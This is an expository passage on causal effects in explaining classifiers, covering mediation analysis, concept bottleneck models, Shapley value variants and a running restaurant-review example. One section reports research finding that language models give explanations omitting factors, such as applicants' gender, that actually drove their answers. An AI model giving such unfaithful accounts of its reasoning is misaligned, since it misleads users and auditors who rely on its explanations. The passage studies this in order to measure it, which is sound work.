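They then split the effect for one neuron at a time. For the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but keep the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in place and give the neuron the value it takes for "man". These are Pearl's natural effects, and they need no cross-world assumption here because a researcher can run both versions of the sentence through the model and record every neuron's value.

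Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried much of the effect, and that some components amplified one another. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the model is not linear. In the restaurant example, by contrast, the sum fell 0.08 short of the total effect because service and food interact. Vig and colleagues also found larger effects in larger models. Their findings held for three models that predict the next word and, to a lesser extent, for models that fill in blanks.

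The 92.6 measures more than bias, because any competent model expects "he" after "the man". A model with no preference after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1 there, and the same reaction to "man" would still give an effect of 12.1. Much of the rest comes from dividing by the small ratio after "nurse".

*What Changed?* (2022) applied the method to versions of GPT-2 that researchers had retrained to reduce bias. The neuron effects were concentrated in the first two layers, which also changed most during retraining. The most influential attention heads were in different layers in different models, so a list of the heads responsible for bias in one model may not apply to another.

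### Finding the concept in the network

Measuring an indirect effect through a neuron does not show what the neuron represents. To measure how service acts through inferred food, a researcher has to know where the network keeps its estimate of the food. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers have moved from single neurons to whole layers, groups of neurons and "directions", which are weighted combinations of neurons. One reason is that an interpretable feature often does not line up with any one neuron, and a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups to search. Finding a direction usually takes an additional tool, such as a small classifier trained on the network's internal values. The tool can pick up information that the network contains but never uses, so the researcher still has to intervene on the direction to check that the network uses it.

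For the restaurant classifier, the experiment would go as follows.

1. Find a direction that tracks the food estimate, using reviews that do mention the food.
2. Run a review that mentions only the waiter, once with a rude waiter and once with a polite one.
3. Run the polite version again, with the direction held at its value from the rude version.

If the score falls from 0.78 to 0.54, the 0.24 difference was passing through the inferred food. If it stays at 0.78, either the classifier doesn't infer the food or the tool found the wrong direction.

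*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on models that answer questions about images. Changing the information about a country inside the model redirected its answer to a question about the capital, so one concept was acting on another internally. The results depended on the combination of technique and direction. One way of overwriting the information redirected nearly every answer to the simpler, direct questions.

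### Bottlenecks without arrows

An engineer can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, first predicts each concept from the input and then predicts the label from the concepts alone. A person can correct a wrongly predicted concept and get a new label.

Dominici and colleagues object to two assumptions in the standard design: that concepts are independent given the input, and that each concept directly causes the label. With this design, if a model sets insurance premiums from smoking and health conditions, changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" leaves the health conditions unchanged.

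The restaurant classifier above becomes a standard bottleneck if each concept is estimated directly from the text. For the review that mentions only a rude waiter, setting the service concept to "good" leaves the food estimate at 0.4 and raises the score by 0.28. Editing the remark about the waiter in the text raises the same model's score by 0.52. The increase is larger because the part of the network that estimates the food also uses that remark. The bottleneck has no arrow from service to food, so changing only the concepts always gives a direct effect.

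Some designs link concepts by correlation. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) models the correlations with a multivariate normal distribution, so correcting one concept also adjusts the others. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) passes a correction along a learned graph to neighbouring concepts and reports that corrections then improve predictions more.

When someone corrects one concept, the model should use correlations to update the others. If a person reports that the food was good, that is evidence about the waiter, and the model should raise its estimate of the service to two-thirds. But making the same adjustment to predict what better food would do at a restaurant repeats the confounding error, because a better cook does not make the waiter polite. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore offers both a standard intervention, which changes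 only the chosen concept's label, and a propagating one, which also changes other concepts. These correspond to the held-fixed and the propagated counterfactual.

### Bottlenecks with arrows

The Causal Concept Graph Model of Dominici and colleagues lets concepts depend on one another. The network computes a hidden value for each concept from the input, then predicts the concept from that value and the other concepts. During training it learns a weight for every possible arrow between concepts. A threshold removes weak arrows and a penalty discourages loops, leaving a causal graph.

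Setting a concept to a value is an intervention on this graph, so only the concepts downstream of it change. If the model has learned the arrow from service to food, setting service to "good" in the waiter-only review raises the food estimate to 0.8 and increases the score by 0.52. If an analyst also sets the food concept, which Dominici and colleagues call blocking, service changes the score only by its controlled direct effect.

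They tested the design on four datasets. On celebrity portraits, it was 78.2% accurate across all concepts and labels, compared with 79.0% for a standard bottleneck and 79.6% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was 93.3% accurate, compared with 92.2% for the bottleneck and 94.9% for the ordinary network. Human corrections spread to other variables, as intended. After seven corrections on the portraits, accuracy on the uncorrected variables rose by about 15 percentage points. In the standard designs, correcting one concept doesn't change the others.

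The blocking test measured the causal concept effect of one variable on another before and after closing every path between them. In the new model, the effect fell to zero on every dataset. On the portraits, 98% of the effect remained in the standard bottleneck and 106% in a variant with richer concept representations. These results mostly follow from the models' designs. Closing every path in a graph has to reduce the effect to zero. Where each concept has its own arrow to the output, holding the others fixed should leave its effect intact.

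The learned arrows are harder to trust. In a published part of the portrait graph, an arrow runs from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick". Under the model's own rule, setting "wearing lipstick" should then leave "attractive" unchanged, but in a published counterfactual it changes the person from not attractive to attractive. The two examples may come from different trained versions of the model, but then the arrow's direction changes between versions. Dominici and colleagues stress that the graph describes the model's inference and not the world, so it is suitable for checking the model but would not support a claim about what lipstick does.

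*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) instead starts from a given causal graph and compiles it into a structure that calculates the result of an intervention exactly. When people can correct only a few concepts, it has them start with those at the top of the graph, because these influence the most other concepts. Its answers always follow the given graph, so they can be wrong if the graph is wrong.

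### A second model that explains the first

A Causal Concept Graph Model explains its own predictions, so it doesn't help someone who already uses another classifier. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to imitate an existing classifier's scores and also predict the concepts. The analyst supplies a causal graph, and the second model computes the concepts in the order of the arrows, each from its causes and its own noise value. A training penalty pushes the noise values towards independence.

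They then follow Pearl's three steps to compute what they call the total concept effect, but in the last step they compute the new score "leaving all the remaining concept predictions fixed". As written, the procedure therefore gives a direct effect even when the graph has an arrow between the concepts. The equations of Goyal and colleagues did much the same for the causal concept effect.

The table applies each procedure to the waiter-only review, assuming that every model ends in the same formula and starts from the same estimates.

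| Procedure | Food estimate afterwards | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the waiter in the text | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Set service, bottleneck without arrows | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Set service, arrow from service to food | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Set service, arrow from service to food, food blocked at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Set service, arrow from food to service | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Set service, DiConStruct as written | 0.4 | 0.28 |

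Moreira and colleagues tested their method on classifiers that recognise warblers in photographs of birds and fraud in online payments. They ran 48 experiments, combining four versions of the method with four graphs for each of three classifiers. Three of the graphs came from algorithms that look for causal structure in data, and the fourth had no arrows between concepts. They report that the second model matched the original classifiers' scores more closely than other concept-based methods did.

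That is evidence of good imitation, but the effects could still be wrong. The evaluation measured accuracy on the task, closeness to the classifier's score and accuracy on the concepts. In some versions, the strength of each arrow also depends on the classifier's score for the input, so the second model has access to the number it is supposed to reproduce. Dominici and colleagues object more generally that a model can match another's predictions without reaching them in the same way. In the restaurant example, a bottleneck without arrows and one with an arrow from service to food could produce identical scores for each review but different effects of service.

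### Arrows between a network's inputs

The same problem appears in a simpler form when a classifier takes a table of named quantities instead of a text. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) considers a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status influences education and job role in the world, but an ordinary network has no causal links between its inputs. Changing the status input therefore does not change the other two, and every indirect effect is zero.

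Some researchers conclude that explanations should treat the inputs as independent, because in the network they are. Reddy and colleagues accept the premise and change the network. They add connections from status to education and job role, following what is known about the world. In each round of training, they first train the rest of the network with these connections frozen. Then they train everything together, with the network computing education and job role from their causes and paying a penalty when the computed values differ from the real ones. Their direct and indirect effects have the same definitions as Pearl's natural effects. (They also describe the total effect as the sum of the two, which fails when the inputs interact.)

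They compared the effects in the trained network with the true effects in the data. In an invented dataset, one input, W, influenced the outcome only through two others. As expected, the added connections reduced the typical error for W's total effect, from 0.08 to 0.04, but made no difference for an input that had only a direct effect, where the error was 0.10 either way.

The new method's advantage varied on real data. Its average error was 0.07 on a dataset of car fuel consumption, against 0.09 for the best rival. It was 0.22 against 0.32 on data about proteins in cells, and 0.54 against 0.56 on a dataset about lung cancer, where the new method's error had a spread of 0.33. Nobody knows the true graph for the cars, so Reddy and colleagues drew one and checked its arrows by asking the language model GPT-3.5. The main comparisons cover only total effects, since most of the rival methods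 have no indirect effects to compare. Reddy and colleagues could not check the indirect effects for the cars without the true equations.

The method builds mediation like that in the diner example into the network. It estimates how the prediction would change if a person's status changed and their education changed as a result. A bank that wants to know how its existing network treats two applicants with the same education but different status still needs the direct effect.

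### Concepts that must contribute separately

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses mediation analysis to train a network as well as to examine it. Its CCW-Net freezes an existing network and adds a layer with one "slot" per concept. Each slot holds a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction indicates how. An attention head combines the slots into the output.

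Unlike in the restaurant example, the treatment here is a flip of a concept's label, from absent to present or back, and the slots are the mediators. A concept's indirect effect is whatever passes through its slot. The direct effect, which would bypass every slot, is zero because the network is built without such a connection. This does not guarantee that each slot carries only its own concept. When Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to a model that flies an aircraft, the placebo's slot carried 36% of the measured effect. In a smaller version of the model, the slot carried 28%, and 98% without the special training.

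The special training adds four criteria to the usual ones.

- **Necessity:** switching on a concept that is absent should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- **Independence:** the separate contributions should add up to the model's total change from an empty state, in which every slot is zero.
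- **Presence:** each concept that is present should contribute at least an equal share.

In the restaurant example, independence would penalise the interaction between service and food. Let an empty slot stand for "poor". Good service alone adds 0.2 to the score and good food alone adds 0.4, but both together add 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the sum of the separate effects. This gives a penalty of 0.04 for every review with good service and good food. Training would push the classifier towards a formula without the product term, even if that term describes diners correctly.

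The necessity criterion is stranger. It requires that switching on an absent concept, such as "good service" in a review of a rude waiter, leave the score unchanged, yet that change in score is the effect an analyst would want to measure. If contributions were exactly additive, and the vector switched on resembled a real one, a concept that adds 0.2 when present would also add 0.2 when switched on, so the criteria could hold together only if the concept had no effect. In practice, each criterion has a small weight in training (0.1, against 1 for the task), so the network can settle on a compromise.

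Setting the service slot never changes the contents of the food slot, so one concept cannot act through another between the slots. The attention head allows a limited influence. Rountree and colleagues prove that changing one slot rescales the weights of all the others by a common factor for each output. Service can therefore change how much weight food receives, which is an interaction, but it cannot change the model's assessment of the food.

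One concept can easily act through another before the slots, because the same frozen network feeds all of them. The food slot may respond to a remark about the waiter, as in the waiter-only review, and CCW-Net would attribute that response to food. The interventional effects that Rountree and colleagues borrow from Vansteelandt and Daniel need no ordering among the mediators and include a separate term for interactions among them. The independence criterion takes the place of that term and pushes it towards zero.

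### What the CCW-Net experiments measured

One experiment used a simulated aircraft that follows another, with four concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Each situation involves one kind of pursuit and one vertical movement, so two of the four concepts are present. In CCW-Net, 94.5% of the measured effect went through the concepts that were present. Without the four criteria, the figure was 88.1%, and the margins of error just overlap. In CW-Net, an earlier design, it was 50.0%, the same as if the effect were spread evenly over four slots, although CW-Net recognised the concepts nearly as well.

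To calculate these percentages, Rountree and colleagues score each slot by comparing situations in which its own label stays the same and another concept changes. For lead pursuit, they compare climbing with diving while the aircraft stays in lead pursuit. They match similar situations from the two groups, switch the slots from one group's values to the other's, and record how much the lead-pursuit slot changes the output.

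That movement is a change in one concept reaching the output through another concept's slot. Part of it may be legitimate, since a slot also encodes how the aircraft is flying its pursuit. But the score counts all of it in the model's favour as long as the slot belongs to a concept that is present. The percentages leave out the effect of the climb and dive slots in the same comparison, which is presumably the main result of switching from climbing to diving. A share of 94.5% therefore means that little of the effect through other slots involves absent concepts, but it doesn't measure how large that effect is.

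In a driving game with three concepts (left, right and straight), only one is present at a time, so that concept's own switch counts. CCW-Net's share was 89.8%, compared with 87.5% without the criteria and 33.1% for CW-Net. CW-Net imitated the original driver far more accurately, with an error of 0.0015 compared with CCW-Net's 0.0419, though both finished the track.

On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, Rountree and colleagues left out the four criteria and compared only the architectures. They set one attribute at a time to absent and measured the change in the output. Attributes that were present accounted for 91.3% of the effect in CCW-Net. In a standard concept bottleneck they accounted for 41.6%, and the rest came from attributes that the birds did not have, although the bottleneck recognised 97.7% of attributes correctly.

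A model's accuracy in recognising concepts is evidently a poor guide to how it uses them. The same was true on the aircraft task, where training a larger version of the model with 10% wrong concept labels reduced the share carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6% but lowered accuracy on the pursuit concepts only from 96.4% to 96.2%.

None of the three tasks is a good test of mediation between concepts. Left, right and straight exclude one another, as do climbing and diving. The bird attributes are assigned by species, not by photograph, so they never vary within a species. Restaurant reviews would be a better test, because service and food vary separately and one can influence the other. Rountree and colleagues call graphs of concepts a natural extension of their method. With an arrow from the service slot to the food slot, part of the food slot's contribution would come from service,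 and the independence criterion would need a rule for which concept gets the credit.

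## Which effect an explanation should report

The classifier gives a score of 0.1 to a review that complains about a rude waiter and poor food. Rewriting only the remarks about the waiter raises the score by 0.2. If the waiter had really been polite, we would expect the score to have risen by 0.6. Better food from the same rude waiter would have raised the score by 0.4. Service therefore matters half as much as food by its direct effect, and one and a half times as much by its total effect.

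The ranking also reverses across all the reviews, though by a smaller margin. Service ranks just ahead of food by total effect (0.52 to 0.50) but behind it by direct effect (0.28 or 0.32, depending on the definition). An owner with money for one improvement would train the waiters if they went by total effect and hire a better cook if they went by direct effect. Service's lead in total effect is also fragile. If 45% of diners liked the food after poor service instead of 40%, the total effect of service would be 0.50, the same as food's.

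### The case for direct effects

Matton and colleagues studied language models that answer a question and then explain the answer in words. They justify their choice of direct effects in roughly four steps.

1. The explanation concerns one answer to one question, so the effect should be the effect for that question and not an average over many.
2. The model receives only the text. If a rude waiter put a diner off the fish, that happened before the model had any part in the matter.
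3. A reason for the answer is something that influenced it directly. A concept that only influenced another concept, which then influenced the answer, is not one of the model's reasons.
4. It is possible to change one concept in the text while the others keep their values.

In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man (A) or a 26-year-old woman (B), each with a line about personality and skills. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender had made no difference, the model would still have chosen B, now a man, about 74% of the time. Instead, it chose B 30% of the time and A, now a woman, 70%. The explanations mentioned the applicants' skills and traits in more than 80% of the trials and their ages in more than 60%, but never their genders.

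A total effect would be the wrong measure of a model's gender preference among applicants for nursing jobs. The men and women who apply may differ in age, training and experience, and a total effect of gender would let those change along with gender. The result would mix the model's preference with facts about the labour market.

To look for such omissions systematically, Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o as an assistant and took these steps for each question.

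1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in the question and their possible values.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced and everything else unchanged.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. (For the swap of genders in the nurse question, the raw percentages give about 0.42.) Because 50 answers are few, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts in other questions.
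4. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original answers and records how often they imply that each concept played a part.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between a concept's measured effect and how often it is mentioned. A score of 1 is a perfect correlation. The table gives the average for 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals. All three models are now several generations old.

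| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models means little, but the patterns behind the scores are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. All three models nearly always answered that they could not tell, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question,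 it was at least as ambiguous, yet both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of income had apparently made them cautious. Swapping the men's wealth made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now the rich one, and its explanations did not mention that either.

A faithfulness score for a single question can be less meaningful when all the concepts have small effects. In one medical question, all nine concepts had effects between 0.00 and 0.04 on GPT-3.5's answers, so its faithfulness score of −0.07 on that question may reflect mostly noise.

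### Where direct effects mislead

The same medical question shows a weakness in the fourth step of the argument. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She is "noted to be anorexic", insists that she is fat, and refuses the hospital's meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. Every explanation from all three models mentioned the eating disorder, but removing the words about anorexia had an effect of only 0.01 to 0.04. The explanations could still be right to credit the disorder, because a model can infer it from her other behaviour. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that removing one of several correlated concepts can underestimate its effect. They suggest changing the correlated concepts together. Replacing a concept's value is less of a problem than removing it, because the new value contradicts what the model would otherwise infer.

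Looking only at the direct effect can also hide influence through proxies. Suppose a hiring classifier ignores gender but subtracts 0.2 for a career break, which 40% of women and 10% of men have on their CVs. Changing only the gender on a CV doesn't change its score, so the direct effect is zero. But the career-break penalty still lowers women's average score by 0.06 more than men's. The zero correctly describes how the classifier treats gender itself, but an auditor who reported only the direct effect would miss this disadvantage.

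Changing one concept while holding everything else fixed sometimes produces a text that nobody would write, such as a medical question about a pregnant man. Matton and colleagues did not replace values in the medical questions because they could not judge which new values were plausible. Even with simpler edits, they found errors in 6% of the rewritten questions from the social bias test and 10% of those from the medical exams, in samples of 50. For example, GPT-4o sometimes changed a concept in one sentence but not in another.

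Two of the four steps hold up well against these objections, namely that an explanation of one answer should concern that answer and that the model receives only the text. The third step is a choice about what to call a reason. Someone can accept that choice for a model's account of its own answer without accepting it for advice to a restaurant owner.

### The case for total effects

Bjøru and colleagues argue that an explanation should report the total effect because it should keep the meaning people will give it without instructions. People normally explain events by their causes, so a reader who learns that a score was low because of the service will assume that better service would have raised it. If better service would also have improved the diner's opinion of the food, the explanation should include that consequence. They also rely on the earlier point that the total effect, unlike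 the direct one, does not depend on the analyst's list of concepts.

The phrase "better service" is ambiguous because it could refer to what happened at the table or to what the review says about it. The owner probably means the first, while an engineer who maintains the classifier means the second. Both would correctly read "the score was low because of the service" as a causal claim, but the effect is 0.6 in the owner's sense and 0.2 in the engineer's.

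A more serious objection is that the total effect depends on a causal graph that is not part of the classifier. In the variant where good management is the only link between service and food, the total effect of service is 0.32 instead of 0.52, even though the reviews and the classifier are the same. The total effect therefore does not describe the classifier alone.

An analyst has to make many decisions when building a causal model, as Bjøru and colleagues did for celebrity photographs. Age and gender are correlated in the photographs, but they treated the correlation as an accident of the collection and modelled the two as independent. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling, although they doubt that the effect is direct, because social expectations might lie in between. Their equation for grey hair, fitted to the same photographs, implies that about three-quarters of people never go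 grey. They admit that other equations would suit the general population better. With those, ageing would turn more people's hair grey, and the total effect of age on the classifier would probably rise.

Total effects can also be nonzero for a concept that the classifier ignores, as could happen with gender in the personal statements. Service would still have a total effect on a classifier that scored reviews by food alone. That effect is useful to the owner, but the engineer could wrongly conclude from it that the classifier responds to remarks about waiters.

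Average direct effects still depend on the world outside the classifier. The natural direct effect of service, for example, depends on how many diners like the food after poor service. Only the difference between the classifier's scores for two particular texts depends on the classifier alone, because any average over texts also depends on which texts people write.

### The case for one route at a time

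Someone checking a decision for discrimination often accepts some effects of a concept and objects to others. For a network that predicts income, Reddy and colleagues consider it acceptable for socioeconomic status to affect the prediction through education and job role, but not directly. Using the total effect to measure discrimination would include the acceptable influence, while using the direct effect would miss any objectionable influence that passes through another concept. A path-specific effect includes only the paths being checked.

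Arguing for path-specific effects requires a causal graph, as arguing for total effects does, but more of the graph's details must be correct. An analyst can often estimate a total effect from a randomised experiment on the first concept, without knowing what lies between it and the prediction. Estimating a path-specific effect requires knowing every mediator on the chosen route and every branch off it. A single arrow can also combine a fair route with an unfair one, as in the Berkeley case. A recanting witness can make the effect impossible to compute from data, and the data cannot determine which routes to choose.

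### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who explain predictions from tables of named features have had the same argument in different terms. A feature's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is its share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. To compute it, an analyst starts from the average, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. The Shapley value is the feature's average credit over all possible orders of revealing the features, and the values of all the features add up to the whole difference.

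The dispute is about what to assume for features the analyst has not yet revealed. If we treat the two concepts as the classifier's inputs, the review with poor service and poor food scores 0.1, and the average score over all reviews is 0.52. The two concepts' values must therefore add up to −0.42.

| Version | Assumption about the unrevealed concept | Service | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | It keeps its overall distribution | −0.140 | −0.280 |
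| Conditional | It has the distribution found in reviews that share the revealed value | −0.155 | −0.265 |
| Causal | It has the distribution that setting the revealed concept would produce | −0.180 | −0.240 |
| Asymmetric causal | As in the causal version, with service always revealed before food | −0.260 | −0.160 |

When poor service is revealed first, 60% of diners still like the food in the marginal version, so the expected score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. In the causal version, only 40% do, so the expected score is 0.26. Revealing poor food first lowers the expected score to 0.20 in both the marginal and causal versions, because food does not influence the waiter. The conditional version gives 0.15, because most diners who disliked the food had rude waiters.

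Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into an algorithm. Changing one of those numbers leaves the others unchanged, even if the real features affect one another. In their example, an algorithm has two inputs that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 half the time. It returns the first input and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The conditional version attributes half of that difference, 0.25, to the ignored input because its value reveals the value of the first, while the marginal version attributes nothing to it. The software package SHAP had presented the marginal calculation as an approximation of the conditional one, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal calculation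 gives the right quantity.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also intervenes on features, but lets a change in one feature affect the features it influences. Its main example is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explain the two predictions in almost the same way, mostly by the temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values give some credit to the season, because it influences the weather, and so explain the two days differently.

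Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected prediction when the feature's value is entered and the unrevealed features keep their distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution responds to the value. In the restaurant review, the −0.18 for service splits into −0.14 direct, which equals its marginal value here, and −0.04 indirect. The total to divide stays the same, so food's share shrinks by 0.04, from −0.28 to −0.24.

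The method of Heskes and colleagues therefore includes the quantity that Janzing and colleagues want and adds the indirect effect, but it requires a causal graph. Heskes and colleagues show how much the graph matters with a model that uses only the second of two correlated features. The first feature gets credit if it causes the second but none if a hidden common cause links them, although the model and the data are identical in both cases. The asymmetric version, which Frye and colleagues had introduced in a conditional form, is even more sensitive to the graph. For a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, each input receives 0.25 whenever the output is 1. Adding an arrow from the first input to the second, even with a strength of zero, changes the values to 0 and 0.5. In the restaurant table, revealing the cause first is enough to put service ahead of food.

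Heskes and colleagues argue that causal values suit human intuition, but they base this on psychological theory and leave user studies for later. Evidence from users does not clearly support their claim. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit of these methods in high-stakes settings, analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that treats every feature as independent. However, clear explanations can still mislead. *FADO* (2026) notes that marginal sampling can combine values that occur neither in ordinary data nor under any intervention in the real system, and the model's output for such a combination may be arbitrary.

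Later papers mostly match the version to the purpose of the explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the marginal version for debugging and the conditional one for measuring predictive importance. Using the conditional version this way is sensible as long as nobody reads the result as an effect. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) objects that both versions misrepresent the process that generated the data, and uses do-Shapley values instead. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats these as the same as the causal values of Heskes and colleagues. The objection is correct, but it matters only to someone asking about that process, and Janzing and colleagues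 were asking about the algorithm.

None of these values is an effect as defined earlier. An effect compares two stated values of a concept, whereas a Shapley value compares the actual value with an average and divides any interaction among the concepts. Changing service from good to poor at every table lowers the average score by 0.52, but the largest Shapley value listed for service is 0.26. Reddy and colleagues make the same criticism of causal Shapley values, which differ from the causal effects obtained by adjusting for confounders.

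### Matching the effect to the question

Each argument above depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. The table lists four common questions, the effect that answers each, and what the analyst needs besides access to the classifier.

| Question | Effect | What else the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier react to something it should ignore? | Held-fixed effect, text by text | Careful edits |
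| What should this person change to get a different outcome? | Total effect of an action the person can take | A causal model of the person's situation |
| Does the decision discriminate? | Direct effect, then the effect along each disputed route | A graph, and a decision about which routes are unfair |
| How will the scores behave in a new population? | None of the averages; the score for each combination of concepts | The new population's mix of concepts |

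An engineer looking for a spurious cue wants to know what the classifier does with the cue itself, so the other concepts should stay put. If the classifier infers poor food from a rude waiter, that inference is part of its reaction and should stay in the measurement. Averages can conceal the problem, so the results should be available for separate groups. In the study by Bjøru and colleagues, adding grey hair to photographs of people whom the network had classified as young changed the label to "old" in 31.8% of cases. For men the figure was 58.0% and for women 18.1%. (Grey hair influences nothing else in their graph, so the direct and total effects agree here, but the poor quality of the generated grey hair may have inflated both figures.)

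An engineer who compares the classifier with human readers has to use the same effect for both. If the classifier scores reviews edited so that only the service differs, the engineer can fairly compare those scores with crowdworkers' ratings of the same reviews. The change in star ratings after a restaurant retrains its waiters is not a fair comparison, because diners' opinions of the food may also have changed.

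Advice should instead rely on the total effect, because following it changes the world. In the earlier example of prices, the direct and indirect effects cancelled. The owner of an expensive restaurant who relied on the direct effect would cut prices and expect a gain of 0.24, but the average score would not change. The direct effect can also understate the benefit of a change. In the hiring example, one more unit of education adds 0.3 to a candidate's score directly and another 0.2 by bringing more experience. A candidate who needs 0.4 more to pass the threshold would have to gain 1.33 units of education according to the direct effect, but 0.8 according to the total effect.

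Bjøru and colleagues call this use of explanations algorithmic recourse and note two ways it differs from explaining a past decision. First, the person must be able to change the concepts, so advice can't be based on an applicant's age, even if age has a large effect. Second, the advice concerns the future. For the review with a rude waiter and poor food, better service would have raised the score by an expected 0.6, but next month's diners will be different people, and for them the owner should expect an increase of 0.52. A job applicant, however, will still be the same person next year, so the analyst should use what they can learn about the applicant from the application.

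The direct effect is the natural one for an audit to measure first because a large one is hard to justify. If swapping only the applicants' genders in the nurse question makes the model switch to whichever applicant is the woman, differences in qualifications can't explain the switch. A direct effect of zero is less conclusive because gender can still affect the prediction indirectly, as in the career-break example. The auditor then has to decide whether the job justifies deducting points for a career break. If it doesn't, the effect through career breaks counts as unfair, and the effect to report is −0.06 for women. If the employer can justify the deduction, the unfair effect is zero, but the gap between men and women remains.

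A concept's average effects can change when the classifier is used on a new population. Suppose the restaurant classifier moves to a town where 90% of diners like the food after good service and 70% like it after poor service. The average score is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 after good service and 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38 after poor service. The total effect of service falls from 0.52 to 0.46, while the natural direct effect rises from 0.28 to 0.34. To predict these new effects, the analyst needs the two new percentages and the original mean score for each of the four combinations of service and food. The prediction holds only if people in the new town write about the same meals in the same way. If they don't, the analyst needs to collect some of their reviews and run the classifier on them.

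### What a report has to state

A statement such as "the effect of service is 0.28" can't be interpreted by itself, because the same classifier and reviews can give values from 0.2 to 0.52 depending on how the effect is defined. A report therefore also has to state the following.

- The concept, and the value it changes from and to, since reversing a change can give a direct effect of a different size.
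- What the other concepts do. They may follow the change, keep the values they had, take one stated value or take random draws from a distribution, and the report should name the distribution.
- The list of concepts and, for any effect that uses a causal graph, the graph and the reasons for its arrows.
- The texts. Toker and colleagues compare an explanation of one prediction with the effect for that text, and an explanation of general behaviour with the effect across the population. A report of an average should say which population, and whether opposite effects could cancel.
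- The scale of the output, such as probability or log-odds. A divergence like the one that Matton and colleagues used has no sign, so it shows that gender mattered but not whom it favoured.
- How the changed texts came about, whether by editing, regeneration or matching, and how many of them contained errors.
- Which parts rest on assumptions that no data can check, with the range of answers if the assumptions fail.

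A report for the engineer could read: "In reviews of rude waiters, we rewrote the remarks about the waiter to describe a polite one and left the remarks about the food alone. The average score rose from 0.26 to 0.54." A report for the owner could read: "If every table had a polite waiter instead of a rude one, we expect the average score to rise from 0.26 to 0.78. This assumes that polite waiters make diners like the food more, and that the link between service and food in our reviews has no other cause." The engineer can check the first report by running the classifier again, but checking the second would take an experiment in a restaurant.
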